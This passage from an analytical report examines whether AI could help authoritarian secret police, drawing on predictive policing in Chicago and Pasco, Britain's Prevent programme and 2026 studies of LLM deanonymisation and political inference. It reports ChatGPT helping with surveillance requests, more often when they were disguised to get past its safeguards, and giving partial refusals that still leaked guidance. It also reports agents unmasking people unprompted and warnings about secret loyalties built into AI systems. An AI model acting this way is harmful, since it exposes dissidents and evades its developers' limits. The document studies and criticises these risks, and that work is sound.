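The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace had made a broader case in their 2022 essay *Spirals of Delusion*. They noted that officials in a dictatorship adjust figures that affect their careers, and that software trained on those figures reproduces the distortions. Democracies have similar problems with biased data, but they have critics who can point out mistakes. Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and considers Yang's study much better evidence.

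Even Yang's test is a limited guide to secret policing. It measured how well software recognised sensitive public posts, but police who can read private messages may have more candid material. Predicting who will organise is also harder than recognising a forbidden post, so the results probably understate the difficulty of prediction.

Karpa and colleagues expect the opposite feedback. They argue that surveillance produces large amounts of data, which improve the government's AI and so make surveillance more effective. Both arguments can be right about different tasks. Fear harms any system that has to infer what people think from what they are willing to say, but it does not harm facial recognition in the same way, because a frightened person's face is as easy to photograph as anyone else's.

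Foreign data can fill some of the gap. Yang and a co-author warned in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that material from democracies was already useful for repressive AI elsewhere. But Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, thinks the benefit is small, because people inside China often use puns, coded phrases and cultural references that rarely appear on Western platforms (*China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, 2026). He advises Chinese people who post abroad to write as plainly as possible, so that censors cannot collect examples of coded language from them.

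Censors can catch up quickly once they know what to look for. In September 2025 microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the remarks rose sharply on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. One WeChat user reported that his private message to a colleague joking about "immortality" never arrived.

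Language models may have eased the data problem since Yang's first experiments. They learn from vast amounts of text from many countries, including a great deal of open criticism of governments, so a police force no longer has to train its software to recognize dissent using only posts by its own frightened citizens. But in six studies, published as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that government control of the media already affects what these models write, through the text on which companies train them.

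Censorship can make a Chinese model worse at political work in a more obvious way. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek had refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. In the same interview, Jennifer Pan described asking it about tickets for the Great Wall and losing the whole conversation when Mao Zedong came up. But Pan also said that some of this censorship happens in the app, not the model, so a security service could presumably avoid that part by using the model without the app.

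The data problem was therefore a serious obstacle for the kind of software Yang tested, but it is probably smaller now. It is still greatest for new slogans, coded language and sudden changes of mood, which are what a government needs to understand in a crisis. Law says that human reviewers in China still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

### When technology helps both sides

Messaging apps make it easier for dissidents to organise, and the phones they run on make it easier for the police to follow people. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu model a contest between a government and an opposition group to find out what happens when technology makes both organising and surveillance easier.

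The government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into prevention, and the group chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organising. S(*r*) is the probability that the government stops the group before it can organise. If that fails, the group brings the government down with probability G(*p*). The government therefore falls with probability [1 − S(*r*)] × G(*p*). Both sides use up resources in their efforts, and better technology reduces the resources needed.

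A government also puts more effort into prevention when it expects more organising. If a group expects that effort, it organises less because its work is more likely to fail.

A simple version of the model, with S(*r*) = *r* and G(*p*) = *p*, shows the result. The government's effort reduces its payoff by *ar*²/2, and the group's effort reduces its payoff by *bp*²/2. Each side then does best, given the other's effort, when *r* = 1/(1 + *ab*) and *p* = *a*/(1 + *ab*). The table starts with the arbitrary values *a* = 2 and *b* = 2 and then halves one or both of them.

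| What technology does | Chance that prevention succeeds | Group's effort | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| Halves the group's costs only | 33% | 0.67 | 44% |
| Halves the government's costs only | 33% | 0.33 | 22% |
| Halves both | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |

Prevention increases in every case, even when the technology helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the greater threat. Dragu and Lupu prove that this holds generally in their model, not only for these numbers. The government's chance of survival can rise or fall. In the last row, the group works harder than at the start, but the government is safer because it now stops half of such groups before anyone hears of them.

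Research on protest movements that have already formed can therefore be misleading. Technology that helps those movements win more often may look like a threat to dictators, even though fewer movements survive long enough to be counted. Dragu and Lupu also conclude that a government able to choose would block technology that helps only the opposition. They suggest WhatsApp as a possible example, since a government could already monitor or shut down the networks it runs on. Facial recognition is their example of technology that mainly helps the state.

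How much power a government already has may also matter. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) presents another model, in which rulers who can repress political activity completely do so, while rulers with moderate capacity may allow open opposition. If AI gave rulers with moderate capacity the means to repress completely, they could therefore stop allowing opposition that they had tolerated partly because they were weak.

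These models assume an opposition group that already exists and knows what it wants, so they don't cover the student with threshold 1, who belongs to no group. They also treat the government as a single player, although Dragu and Lupu mention that it has to pay its agents and may lose some control over them.

### Who carries out the orders

In Dragu and Przeworski's model, the ruler and the agents both do better, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power, when agents can pursue only political ambitions than when they can also choose corruption. This holds even though political ambition reduces the ruler's own benefits from power and corruption does not. The chance to make money on the side distorts the incentives of the agents who are supposed to look for threats.

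Software can't be bribed, so a ruler who replaced some officers with it might gain more than the savings on their salaries. Roberts similarly says that AI could reduce a government's dependence on people whose interests differ from its own. But people still have to buy the software, choose its settings and report the results, and they can be corrupt or ambitious too. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials and vendors to manipulate automated systems much as officials have always manipulated reports.

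A ruler's need for loyalty also leads to bad advice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper, models a dictator whose past repression gives him more to lose if he is overthrown. He increasingly chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, and so makes more serious mistakes. AI might offer competent advice without the risk that the adviser would stage a coup. It would help only if it had honest information and the ruler believed unwelcome answers. East German leaders often did not believe unwelcome information in 1989.

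Subordinates can also refuse to act. Suppose an order to shoot at a crowd needs 100 people to carry out, and each has a 99 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is 37 percent. If automation cut the number to five, the chance that all obey would be 95 percent.

A real ruler does not need everyone to obey, and soldiers do not decide independently. They have thresholds for disobeying, because refusing an order is safer when others have already refused it. An army can therefore seem completely reliable until a few people disobey and many others follow. Commanders in Leipzig hesitated partly because they feared this. Armed drones that all ran the same software would instead all carry out an order or, if their developers had built in a rule against it, all refuse.

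Amodei worries most about the first possibility. He thinks fully autonomous weapons could put too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could use force against a population without anyone else's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make a similar argument about seizures of power, including in democracies, in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*. People who try to take over a country have normally needed soldiers, officials and others to help them, or at least not to resist. If AI can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a very small group might no longer need their cooperation, and the public would lose the protection that their refusal provides.

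That protection has often failed. It did not stop the Anfal campaign in Iraq, and Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the Iranian government's survival of the January 2026 uprising to live ammunition and foreign militias. Governments have long brought in foreigners because they have fewer ties to the crowd. Still, a government that needs many willing people has to recruit, pay and watch them, and some of them may change sides.

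AI could also create a new loyalty problem. Davidson and his co-authors warn that the head of an AI company could give systems secret loyalties that others would be unable to detect. A ruler who had replaced thousands of officers with AI would depend on a few engineers, possibly in another country, and might be unable to check whom the software really served. Stalin kept his investigators few and divided because he feared them, and a cautious later ruler might be just as reluctant to hand their work to a single AI system.

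Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid their AI systems from helping with coups, both in the documents that describe how the systems should behave and in contracts with governments. They also recommend that AI systems follow the law. This rule would do little against preventive repression in a dictatorship, where the government writes the law and much of what the secret police do is legal. Whether an AI system refuses to help with such repression depends mainly on how its developer trained it and on whether the police can obtain a version without those limits.

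## Trials of person-based prediction by police in democracies

The calculations about rare opponents used invented error rates because secret police do not publish real ones. Police in democracies have also tried to identify people before they act, and auditors, journalists and courts have examined some of those attempts in detail. Two American forces used person-based predictive policing, which scores individuals on their risk of committing or suffering a crime. Britain relies instead on teachers, doctors and other professionals to report people who worry them.

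### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began forecasting who would be involved in gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, and its first version used only two numbers. The first was how often police had arrested a person together with someone who later became a homicide victim. The second counted indirect links, in which the person had been arrested with someone who had also been arrested with a later victim. Recent arrests had more weight, and each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. This version did not use a person's own record of violence.

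Headquarters staff adjusted the selection using their own intelligence, and in March 2013 they sent district commanders a list of 426 people. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, examined the following year, when 405 people in Chicago died by homicide. The rates in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
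| On the list | 426 | 3 | 1 in 142 |
| Not on the list, but linked to an earlier victim through arrests | 17,754 | 64 | 1 in 277 |
| Arrested before, without such a link | 855,527 | 253 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| No arrest record | almost 2 million | 85 | about 1 in 23,000 |

People on the list were about 160 times as likely to be killed as residents with no arrest record, so the model had found a real pattern. But only 3 of the 426 people listed were among the year's 405 victims, so precision and recall were both about 0.7 percent. Listing everyone with a link would have covered 17 percent of the victims but lowered precision to about 0.4 percent.

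Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with others who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories but whom the police had left off. The people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. Homicides across the city fell after the list came out, but the decline had started earlier. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had begun in October 2012, they found a drop of about the same size.

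The clearest difference was in arrests. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, although this estimate rests on only nine arrests in the first group and five in the second. People on the list were also about 50 percent more likely to have a contact card, the form officers use to record an encounter, but the extra contact did not explain the extra arrests. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects, although the model had picked out the people on it as likely victims.

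The pilot was a poor test of whether an accurate forecast could save lives, because the police did little with the forecasts. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do about the people on their lists. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answered for results, and in more than two-thirds of the presentations nobody mentioned the list.

Later versions used more information, including a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence or weapons, and the times they had been shot. By 2015 the developers reported that 29 percent of the 400 highest-ranked people had been involved in gun violence within 18 months, as victims or offenders. That is far better than the first version, and it shows how much more accurate a forecast can be when the police look only at a group in which violence is common. But the figure counts only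 offenders the police identified, so it partly reflects whom they investigated. No independent evaluator tested the second to fifth versions.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) described how the programme had spread. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The model scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, but did not score shooting victims who had no arrests. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was a gang member, although the department's own data listed only 16 percent as gang members.

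Scores also reached people who had no training in using them. Officers wrote them into arrest reports, and the department shared them with the county sheriff and sometimes with prosecutors. A high score could help put someone into a programme of tougher prosecution. Police and outreach workers visited some people because of their scores, and those people could then face harsher charges if they were arrested again, even if they had never been convicted. The *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained a version of the list after a long legal battle and, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, found people on it who had never been charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession. The department ended the scoring programme on 1 November 2019.

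### Home visits in Pasco County

In 2011 Sheriff Chris Nocco of Pasco County, Florida, began a programme that scored residents, presenting it as an objective way to concentrate on the few people who commit most crimes. Residents received points for being a suspect and for arrests, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Their scores rose further if they missed a court date or appeared in five or more police reports, including as a witness or victim. Every three months analysts cut the resulting list by hand to about 100 people.

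Deputies then visited those people at home repeatedly, usually without a warrant or evidence of a new crime. Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi reported in the *Tampa Bay Times* in 2020 that the programme had affected almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. Deputies went to the home of one 15-year-old at least 21 times in about five months. His only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend. A former deputy described the instructions as "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". If families did not cooperate, deputies looked for other violations and fined them for overgrown grass or missing house numbers.

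The office also kept a separate list of schoolchildren who it thought might turn to crime, using poor grades, absences and a history of abuse as warning signs. About 420 children were on it in 2020, and their parents did not know. As with Iraq's school registers, officials used family circumstances to judge teenagers who might have done nothing wrong.

Nocco's office credited the programme with a fall in burglaries and thefts. The reporters found that property crime had fallen by a similar amount in the largest neighbouring jurisdictions, and that violent crime had risen only in Pasco. This undercuts the sheriff's main argument, but it is weaker evidence than the Chicago study because nobody compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it.

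In 2021 four residents, including parents of people on the list, sued with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. The sheriff's office settled in December 2024, 13 years after the first visits. It admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights, paid them $105,000 and agreed not to restart the programme, which it had already stopped.

### How past policing distorts the scores

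Chicago and Pasco both calculated scores largely from arrests. An arrest depends on what a person does and on whether an officer was there to see it, so the scores mixed the two.

Suppose that two young men each carry a small amount of an illegal drug on one day in ten. Police stop the first man 20 times a year because he lives on a street they patrol heavily, and the second man five times. On average, they arrest the first man twice a year and the second once every two years. If they then divide the next year's stops in proportion to arrests, the first man again gets four times as many stops and, on average, four times as many arrests. He looks like the greater risk in the records, although both men carry drugs equally often. More data will not correct the mistake, because the new data come from stops divided in the same way. If the police shift even more of their stops to the first man,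 the gap in arrests grows.

The distortion is smaller for crimes that police learn about even when no officer is nearby. Police learn of nearly every murder, so counting murder victims was a fair test of the Chicago list, and by that test the list did not protect the people on it. Their outcomes clearly differed only in arrests for shootings, which depend on whom detectives choose to investigate. A department that judged the list by those arrests could have called it a success.

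In Chicago, a suspect whom prosecutors released without charge kept the points that the arrest had added to their risk score. The Inspector General recommended that any future model treat arrests that end in conviction differently from those that do not. That would remove some mistakes, but police decisions about whom to arrest would still partly distort the conviction data.

### Prevent and the search for radicalisation

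Britain's Prevent programme, which began in 2003, tries to identify people at risk of being drawn into supporting or committing terrorism. Since 2015, schools, universities, councils, prisons, police and health services have had a legal duty to help. A teacher who is worried about a pupil can send a form to the police, and specialist officers check it against police records. They pass the more serious cases to Channel, a panel led by the local council, which can offer mentoring, religious guidance or careers advice. People can refuse this support, and a referral does not give anyone a criminal record.

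Referrals to Prevent have risen quickly. UK Parliament's *Prevent Statistics 2025* (2025), a ministerial statement, gives 6,922 for the year to March 2024 and 8,778 for the following year. *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026) reports 10,293 for the year to September 2025, the highest since records began in 2015. According to ASIS International's *Prevent program referrals*, Channel panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, and a little over half of the people adopted agreed to take part. So only about one referral in ten led to anyone accepting support.

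Fear of missing a case explains part of the gap. A researcher told a UK Parliament committee that training and news of attacks keep teachers on high alert, because overlooking someone could have such serious consequences. An unnecessary referral has few consequences for the teacher. In *Lessons for Prevent*, Anderson (2025), the interim commissioner who oversaw the programme, wrote that publicity about a mass stabbing in Southport had probably caused a surge in referrals in early 2025. Referral figures therefore depend on how worried professionals are as well as how many people are at risk, much as arrest figures depend on where police patrol.

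More than half of those referred are children. England's Children's Commissioner reported in August 2026 that the authorities had closed 79 percent of the 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 without taking them further in the programme.

Most referrals that go no further look like false positives, but nobody can be sure. Axel Rudakubana's school referred him three times between 2019 and 2021, and each time police rejected the case before it reached Channel. In July 2024 he murdered three girls in Southport. Ali Harbi Ali's school referred him in 2014, and Channel accepted him. He hid his beliefs from the mentor at their only meeting, as people under Stasi surveillance often did from those sent to discover their views. Nobody arranged another meeting, and in 2021 he murdered the MP David Amess. Anderson called the handling of Ali's case a long string of failings, but doubted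 that better work would necessarily have uncovered his intentions or prevented a murder several years later.

The number of people Prevent diverted from terrorism is just as uncertain. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) puts the number supported since 2015 at more than 6,000, but some of them would probably never have harmed anyone. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (November 2026) found evidence that support helped the people who received it. The auditors also wrote that it is "inherently difficult to prove" that the programme reduces terrorism, so they could not reach their usual verdict on value for money.

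Defenders of Prevent argue that it costs little compared with one attack and offers help where the alternative may be prosecution. The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* reports a budget of £38.7 million for 2025–26 and Anderson's finding that 80 percent of British Muslims supported the programme. Critics doubt its fairness and its results. In Amnesty International UK's *Once again, Prevent's own data shows it cannot tackle rising extremism*, racial justice lead Alba Kapoor calls it discriminatory and incompatible with human rights law, and points out that 80 percent of cases were not thought to need Channel. In *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective* (2026), the campaign group Prevent Watch complains that the government has done little to evaluate Channel after more than ten years of legal duties.

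The critics are right that there is little evidence that Prevent achieves its aim, but the high rejection rate is weaker evidence against it than they suggest. If police quickly discard most weak referrals and send people to ordinary services, a high rejection rate may show that the screening works. The harm depends on how a referral affects pupils whose cases police soon close, which the headline statistics do not measure.

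Prevent is now limited mainly by how much time people have to judge cases. The National Audit Office found that workloads were growing, panels were discussing more borderline cases, and the risk of inconsistent decisions between areas was rising. More than half of those referred had no identified ideology, which makes their cases harder to judge. The Home Office is testing new ways to spot people at risk online. Software that found more of them would lengthen the queue of cases unless the government also paid for more people to assess them.

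### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some individual crime prediction. Article 5(1)(d) forbids companies and authorities to sell, introduce or use an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is based solely on profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone) or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble links the ban to the presumption of innocence, saying that people should be judged on what they have actually done, not on a prediction drawn from such things as their nationality, their debts or where they live.

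The article exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Detectives may therefore use software to sort evidence against a suspect. The preamble also allows tools that look for financial fraud in suspicious transactions, or that help customs officers find drugs based on known trafficking routes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban generally does not cover forecasts about locations, because they do not assess individuals.

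The ban's reach depends largely on the word "solely". A police force could argue that its analysts also review every name, as headquarters staff did in Chicago, or that the arrests it relies on are verifiable facts. The argument about human review is weak if the reviewers merely approve what the software suggests, but a court would have to examine how the force worked. Systems that escape the ban because they use more than profiling still count as "high-risk" and must meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

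The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and was still in force in late 2026. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but each country decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

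The ban has two large gaps in relation to political dissent. It covers only predictions of criminal offences, so it would not apply to a system that estimated who might join a lawful protest, although other rules might. The whole Act also exempts AI used exclusively for national security, the field in which intelligence services monitor political movements.

### Forecasting crime and forecasting dissent

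In Chicago, researchers could check the list against 405 murders without relying on anyone's opinion of the people on it. Secret police have no equally independent measure of dissent. They could count political arrests, forbidden posts or attendance at banned protests, but these counts all depend on where officers look and what the government currently forbids. Secret police would therefore get worse feedback on their predictions than police get for ordinary crime, and software trained on such records would mainly learn to find people who resemble those officers already suspected.

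Prevent is the closer comparison, because "susceptibility" to radicalisation, like future dissent, has no agreed outcome to check predictions against. After more than 20 years, auditors cannot say how many attacks Prevent has stopped. A regime searching for future dissidents would have the same difficulty and less reason to admit it.

The use of social links probably does carry over to political policing. Chicago's first model relied entirely on who had been arrested with whom, and a political police force could apply the same method to the friends of known activists, as the Stasi did by hand. It would probably find people who are much more likely than average to organise. But 99 percent of Chicago's homicide victims were not on the list, and most of the people who marched in Leipzig were likewise missing from the Stasi's survey of opposition groups.

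Person-based prediction can harm people even when it is inaccurate. Pasco's deputies disrupted families using a crude points system, and a government that wanted its critics to leave town could copy the method without improving it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by governments ranging from the United States to China. In both democracies and autocracies, it finds that gaps in regulation left misuse undeterred and that users neglected the human checks meant to catch errors. Oversight was also weak in Chicago, where any officer could look up a score and no supervisor monitored how officers used it.

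Democracies differed from dictatorships more in what happened after the programmes went wrong than in the programmes themselves. In Chicago, an inspector general could question police officials. In Pasco, a newspaper could obtain dispatch logs, and residents could sue in federal court. People on a political watch list in a dictatorship usually cannot find out that they are on it.

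## Controlled tests of what language models can infer about people

Police in Chicago and Pasco County scored people mainly from arrest records, which contain nothing about most of the population. Language models can use ordinary writing, and many people with no police record have posted hundreds of comments online. Experiments published in 2026 measured how well models can name the person behind an anonymous account or infer which party someone supports, and how readily a public chatbot helps with surveillance work.

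### Naming the person behind an account

People who criticise a government online often use a pseudonym. An investigator could sometimes identify them from details they had let slip, such as a city, an employer and an unusual hobby, but this might take hours, so few accounts were worth the trouble. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether AI agents, which can search the web and work through several steps by themselves, could do this work instead (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026).

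The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the answers. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames, web addresses and similar identifiers but kept broader details such as universities, locations and interests. An agent then tried to identify each person.

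The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67 percent) and the wrong one in 25, so 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each search cost between $1 and $4. On Reddit, a much larger discussion site, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had posted in a forum on software careers. Many of the career posts were about general engineering topics and contained few distinctive details.

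A second test ran in the opposite direction, from a known person to an unknown account. Police face the same task when they already suspect someone and want to know what she writes under another name. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They compared language models with an older technique that two computer scientists used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The table shows recall, the share of people whose account each method found, at two levels of strictness.

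| Method | Recall when 90% of matches are right | Recall when 99% of matches are right |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching technique | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Language models compare summaries of the profiles | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| A second model also reasons about the best candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older technique needs information in fixed categories and failed on free text. Adding a model that could compare the candidates with each other made the largest difference at the strictest setting. A larger pool of candidates gave people only modest protection. When 90 percent of matches were correct, recall fell from 68 percent among 1,000 candidates to 55 percent among 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues project about 45 percent among a million.

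Everyone in this test had an account to find, but most people a police force might search for have no secret account. The team therefore ran another test on Reddit histories that included 5,000 users with no match. They estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find 9 percent of those matches, and 90 percent of the matches it reported would be correct.

That last figure is doubtful. Among a million users, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine of them, so the figure holds only if the method makes no more than one mistake among all the rest. A sample of 5,000 is far too small to show that errors are that rare. The finding is more convincing where matches are common, for example when police search for the accounts of people who have already told friends that they write anonymously.

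### Why most real accounts are harder

The users in these tests were not trying to hide their identities. Someone who links to her LinkedIn page has no reason to avoid mentioning her employer, and removing the link afterwards does not make her posts as careful as a dissident's. A reader raised this objection in response to *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, the team's summary for a wider audience, and the researchers accept that their success rates are probably too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same for ordinary accounts.

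Tests on interviews that Anthropic published with the names removed come closer to a real case. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had described their research, and judged that it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other kinds of work. Only 43 (3.4 percent) produced a match that was consistent across repeated searches, and nobody has confirmed those matches with the interviewees.

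Wen and Li then wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The best models of 2026 identified 47 to 48 percent of these people. Part of the difference from the search of real interviews comes from the method, since that search used a smaller model and a stricter check. But the people in the artificial interviews had also put a lot about themselves online, and Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the whole population.

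Recall varied widely by occupation. Averaged over all models and counting only high-confidence answers, it was 51 percent for professors and 6 percent for actors. A professor's university, subject and publications are listed in public indexes and together usually identify one person, while dozens of actors share the same film credits. Academics, who have often been prominent in opposition movements, are therefore among the easiest people to identify.

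In some cases the right name was among the search results but the model settled on someone else, and in 82 percent of those cases it then named a specific wrong person. If police acted on that answer, they would suspect a stranger because of something another person wrote.

Developers have limited means of preventing such searches. When Wen and Li repeated the test on 143 of the interviews with an added instruction not to identify anyone, average success fell from 75 to 22 percent, but some models ignored the instruction, and others found the name and withheld it. Two of the five best results came from open-weight models, which a police force could download and run without any such instruction. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting misuse even on a company's own servers, because the individual steps look like ordinary summarising and searching. Agents can also identify people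 without being asked, which *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tests by giving them harmless analytical tasks.

### What 100,000 accounts would cost

At $1 to $4 per account, an agent could search for the owners of 100,000 accounts for $100,000 to $400,000. Following one or two people on foot for four weeks costs roughly as much, by Bankston and Soltani's estimate. If a human investigator needed three hours per account, the same search would take about 170 officers a full year and cost $15 million at $50 an hour.

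The value of the results depends on which success rate applies. The table uses the rate from the Hacker News test for one case and the 3.4 percent from the real interviews for the other. Both cases assume that the agent names the wrong person as often as it did on Hacker News, 25 times in 338.

| 100,000 accounts | Owners as easy to find as in the test | Owners as hard to find as the interviewees |
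|---|---|---|
| Right names | 66,900 | 3,400 |
| Wrong names | 7,400 | 7,400 |
| Precision | 90% | 32% |
| Cost per right name | $1.50 to $6 | $29 to $116 |

The second column combines two studies that used different models, so it is only a rough guide. Its lower precision is another example of the rare-event problem. The same number of mistakes reduces precision more when there are fewer right answers to find.

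Even in the second case, $116 per person is very little for a security service. Checking the names would cost much more. Spending one working day on each of the 74,300 names in the first column would occupy about 340 officers for a year and cost around $30 million. The agent makes it cheap to collect and read what people have written, but the police still have to judge whether each name is right and the person matters.

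A government that can order a website to hand over a user's details does not need such a search. The method matters most for accounts on foreign platforms, where critics at home and in exile may have thought they were out of reach.

### Guessing party support from talk about other things

Identifying an author does not reveal her political views if she avoids writing about politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could infer which party Americans supported from what they wrote about other subjects. They used arguments by 3,511 members of Debate.org, where users could state their party, and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users. They labelled the Reddit users Republican or Democrat according to whether members of a Republican or a Democratic forum had welcomed their comments, and excluded both forums from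 the test.

The models received no examples of what each side tends to write. For every text, they chose a party and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the two parties had almost equal numbers of users, guessing would score about 0.5. The table gives scores for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

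| What the model read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on a non-political topic | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| All of a person's non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| All of a person's political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The model could infer little about a person from one comment about cars or films, but much more from a collection of them. The researchers combined a person's texts by taking the model's majority answer across the texts where it was most confident. On Reddit, this raised the model's score on non-political writing almost to its score on political writing.

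On Debate.org, texts about religion (with a score of 0.74), science (0.70) and health (0.69) were nearly as revealing as texts about politics, while those about sports, music, fashion and films were less so. Confidence was high for texts containing words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", because these have acquired political associations in the United States. Topics ranked in a similar order for GPT-4o and for a much smaller open-weight model, so the clues seem to lie in the subjects themselves. The results held up when the researchers removed texts that might have contained open political content.

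The test was easier than the task secret police would face. The users had stated their party or joined partisan forums, so they were probably less guarded than most people. Everyone belonged to one of two groups of equal size. They all wrote in English about life in the United States, where people argue openly about which tastes go with which party. In a dictatorship, hardly anyone declares support for the opposition, so there are few known cases to check guesses against.

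Testing on groups of equal size also makes the scores look better than they would in practice. Suppose a model classified 80 percent of each group correctly in a country where three people in ten oppose the government. Among 1,000 citizens, it would list 240 of the 300 opponents and 140 of the 700 others, so 63 percent of the people listed would be opponents. That is accurate enough to estimate public opinion in a city, but more than a third of the people on the list would support the government or not care. A list of organisers would be far less accurate because they are much rarer.

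On the other hand, both models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that a later and larger open-weight model sorted political statements into left and right with 98 percent accuracy on one dataset and 84.5 percent on another. But those statements were openly political, so classifying them is much easier than inferring someone's politics from comments about films.

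### Asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance

A police force also needs systems that collect and sort information, and it may lack the engineers to build them. Hussain and Vincent tested how much help OpenAI's chatbot would give in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026). Between March and May 2026, they typed 110 requests into the public website without logging in, as any new user could. Half were plain, and half used misleading framing to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

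ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones. The table combines both sets of requests.

| Kind of request | Examples | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | Camera networks, biometric checkpoints | 12 of 15 |
| Individual targeting | Profiling or locating a particular person | 12 of 17 |
| Surveillance code | Programs for face matching or monitoring messages | 11 of 17 |
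| Privacy inference | Guessing someone's health, beliefs or immigration status | 11 of 16 |
| Disinformation and censorship | Fake news articles, influence campaigns | 8 of 18 |
| Autonomous surveillance | Monitoring that runs with little human review | 8 of 15 |
| Combined systems | Social credit schemes, plans for suppressing protest | 11 of 12 |

Among the plain requests, ChatGPT answered all four about combined systems and six of the seven about infrastructure, but only four of the eleven about disinformation and two of the seven about autonomous surveillance. Hussain and Vincent think a request that reads like an ordinary engineering job does not look harmful, even if the finished system could be used against a whole population.

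Some refusals were only partial. When asked about a government tool for suppressing protest, ChatGPT said it could not help identify or "neutralise" dissidents, but then described how such a system would find organisers and forecast demonstrations. Automated tests that look for the wording of a refusal could count an answer like this as safe.

The percentages describe only this set of requests. The researchers wrote the requests with help from another AI model and revised them after seeing how ChatGPT responded to early versions. One person graded the answers, although two AI models agreed with the grades in 85 to 95 percent of cases. OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model its public site uses, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

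The grades also show only whether the chatbot gave relevant guidance. Much of it is available in manuals and forums, and the study did not compare ChatGPT with a web search. Hussain and Vincent expect a skilled surveillance engineer to gain little. They worry more about people with few skills and states with little technical capacity, for whom one conversation could replace a long search through technical documents.

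### From opinions to actions

None of these experiments tested whether a model can predict who will start to oppose a government. In the linking tests, people had already written something, and the agent only had to identify them. The Stasi started from the same point when it opened a case against persons unknown over anonymous leaflets. In the test of party support, the model estimated an opinion the person already held, and people can hold an opinion for decades without acting on it.

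In *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media*, Pera and Aiello (2025) trained models to recognise four stages of participation in Reddit comments: naming a shared problem, urging others to act, announcing an intention to act, and reporting having taken part. The best model scored 0.71 for detecting any of these and 0.52 for telling the stages apart. Although the comments came from forums about activism and rights, only 14 of the 369 in the original labelled sample expressed an intention to act, and nine reported having done so. Such comments would be even rarer where announcing a protest can lead to prison. Pera and Aiello did not check whether people who announced a plan carried it out.

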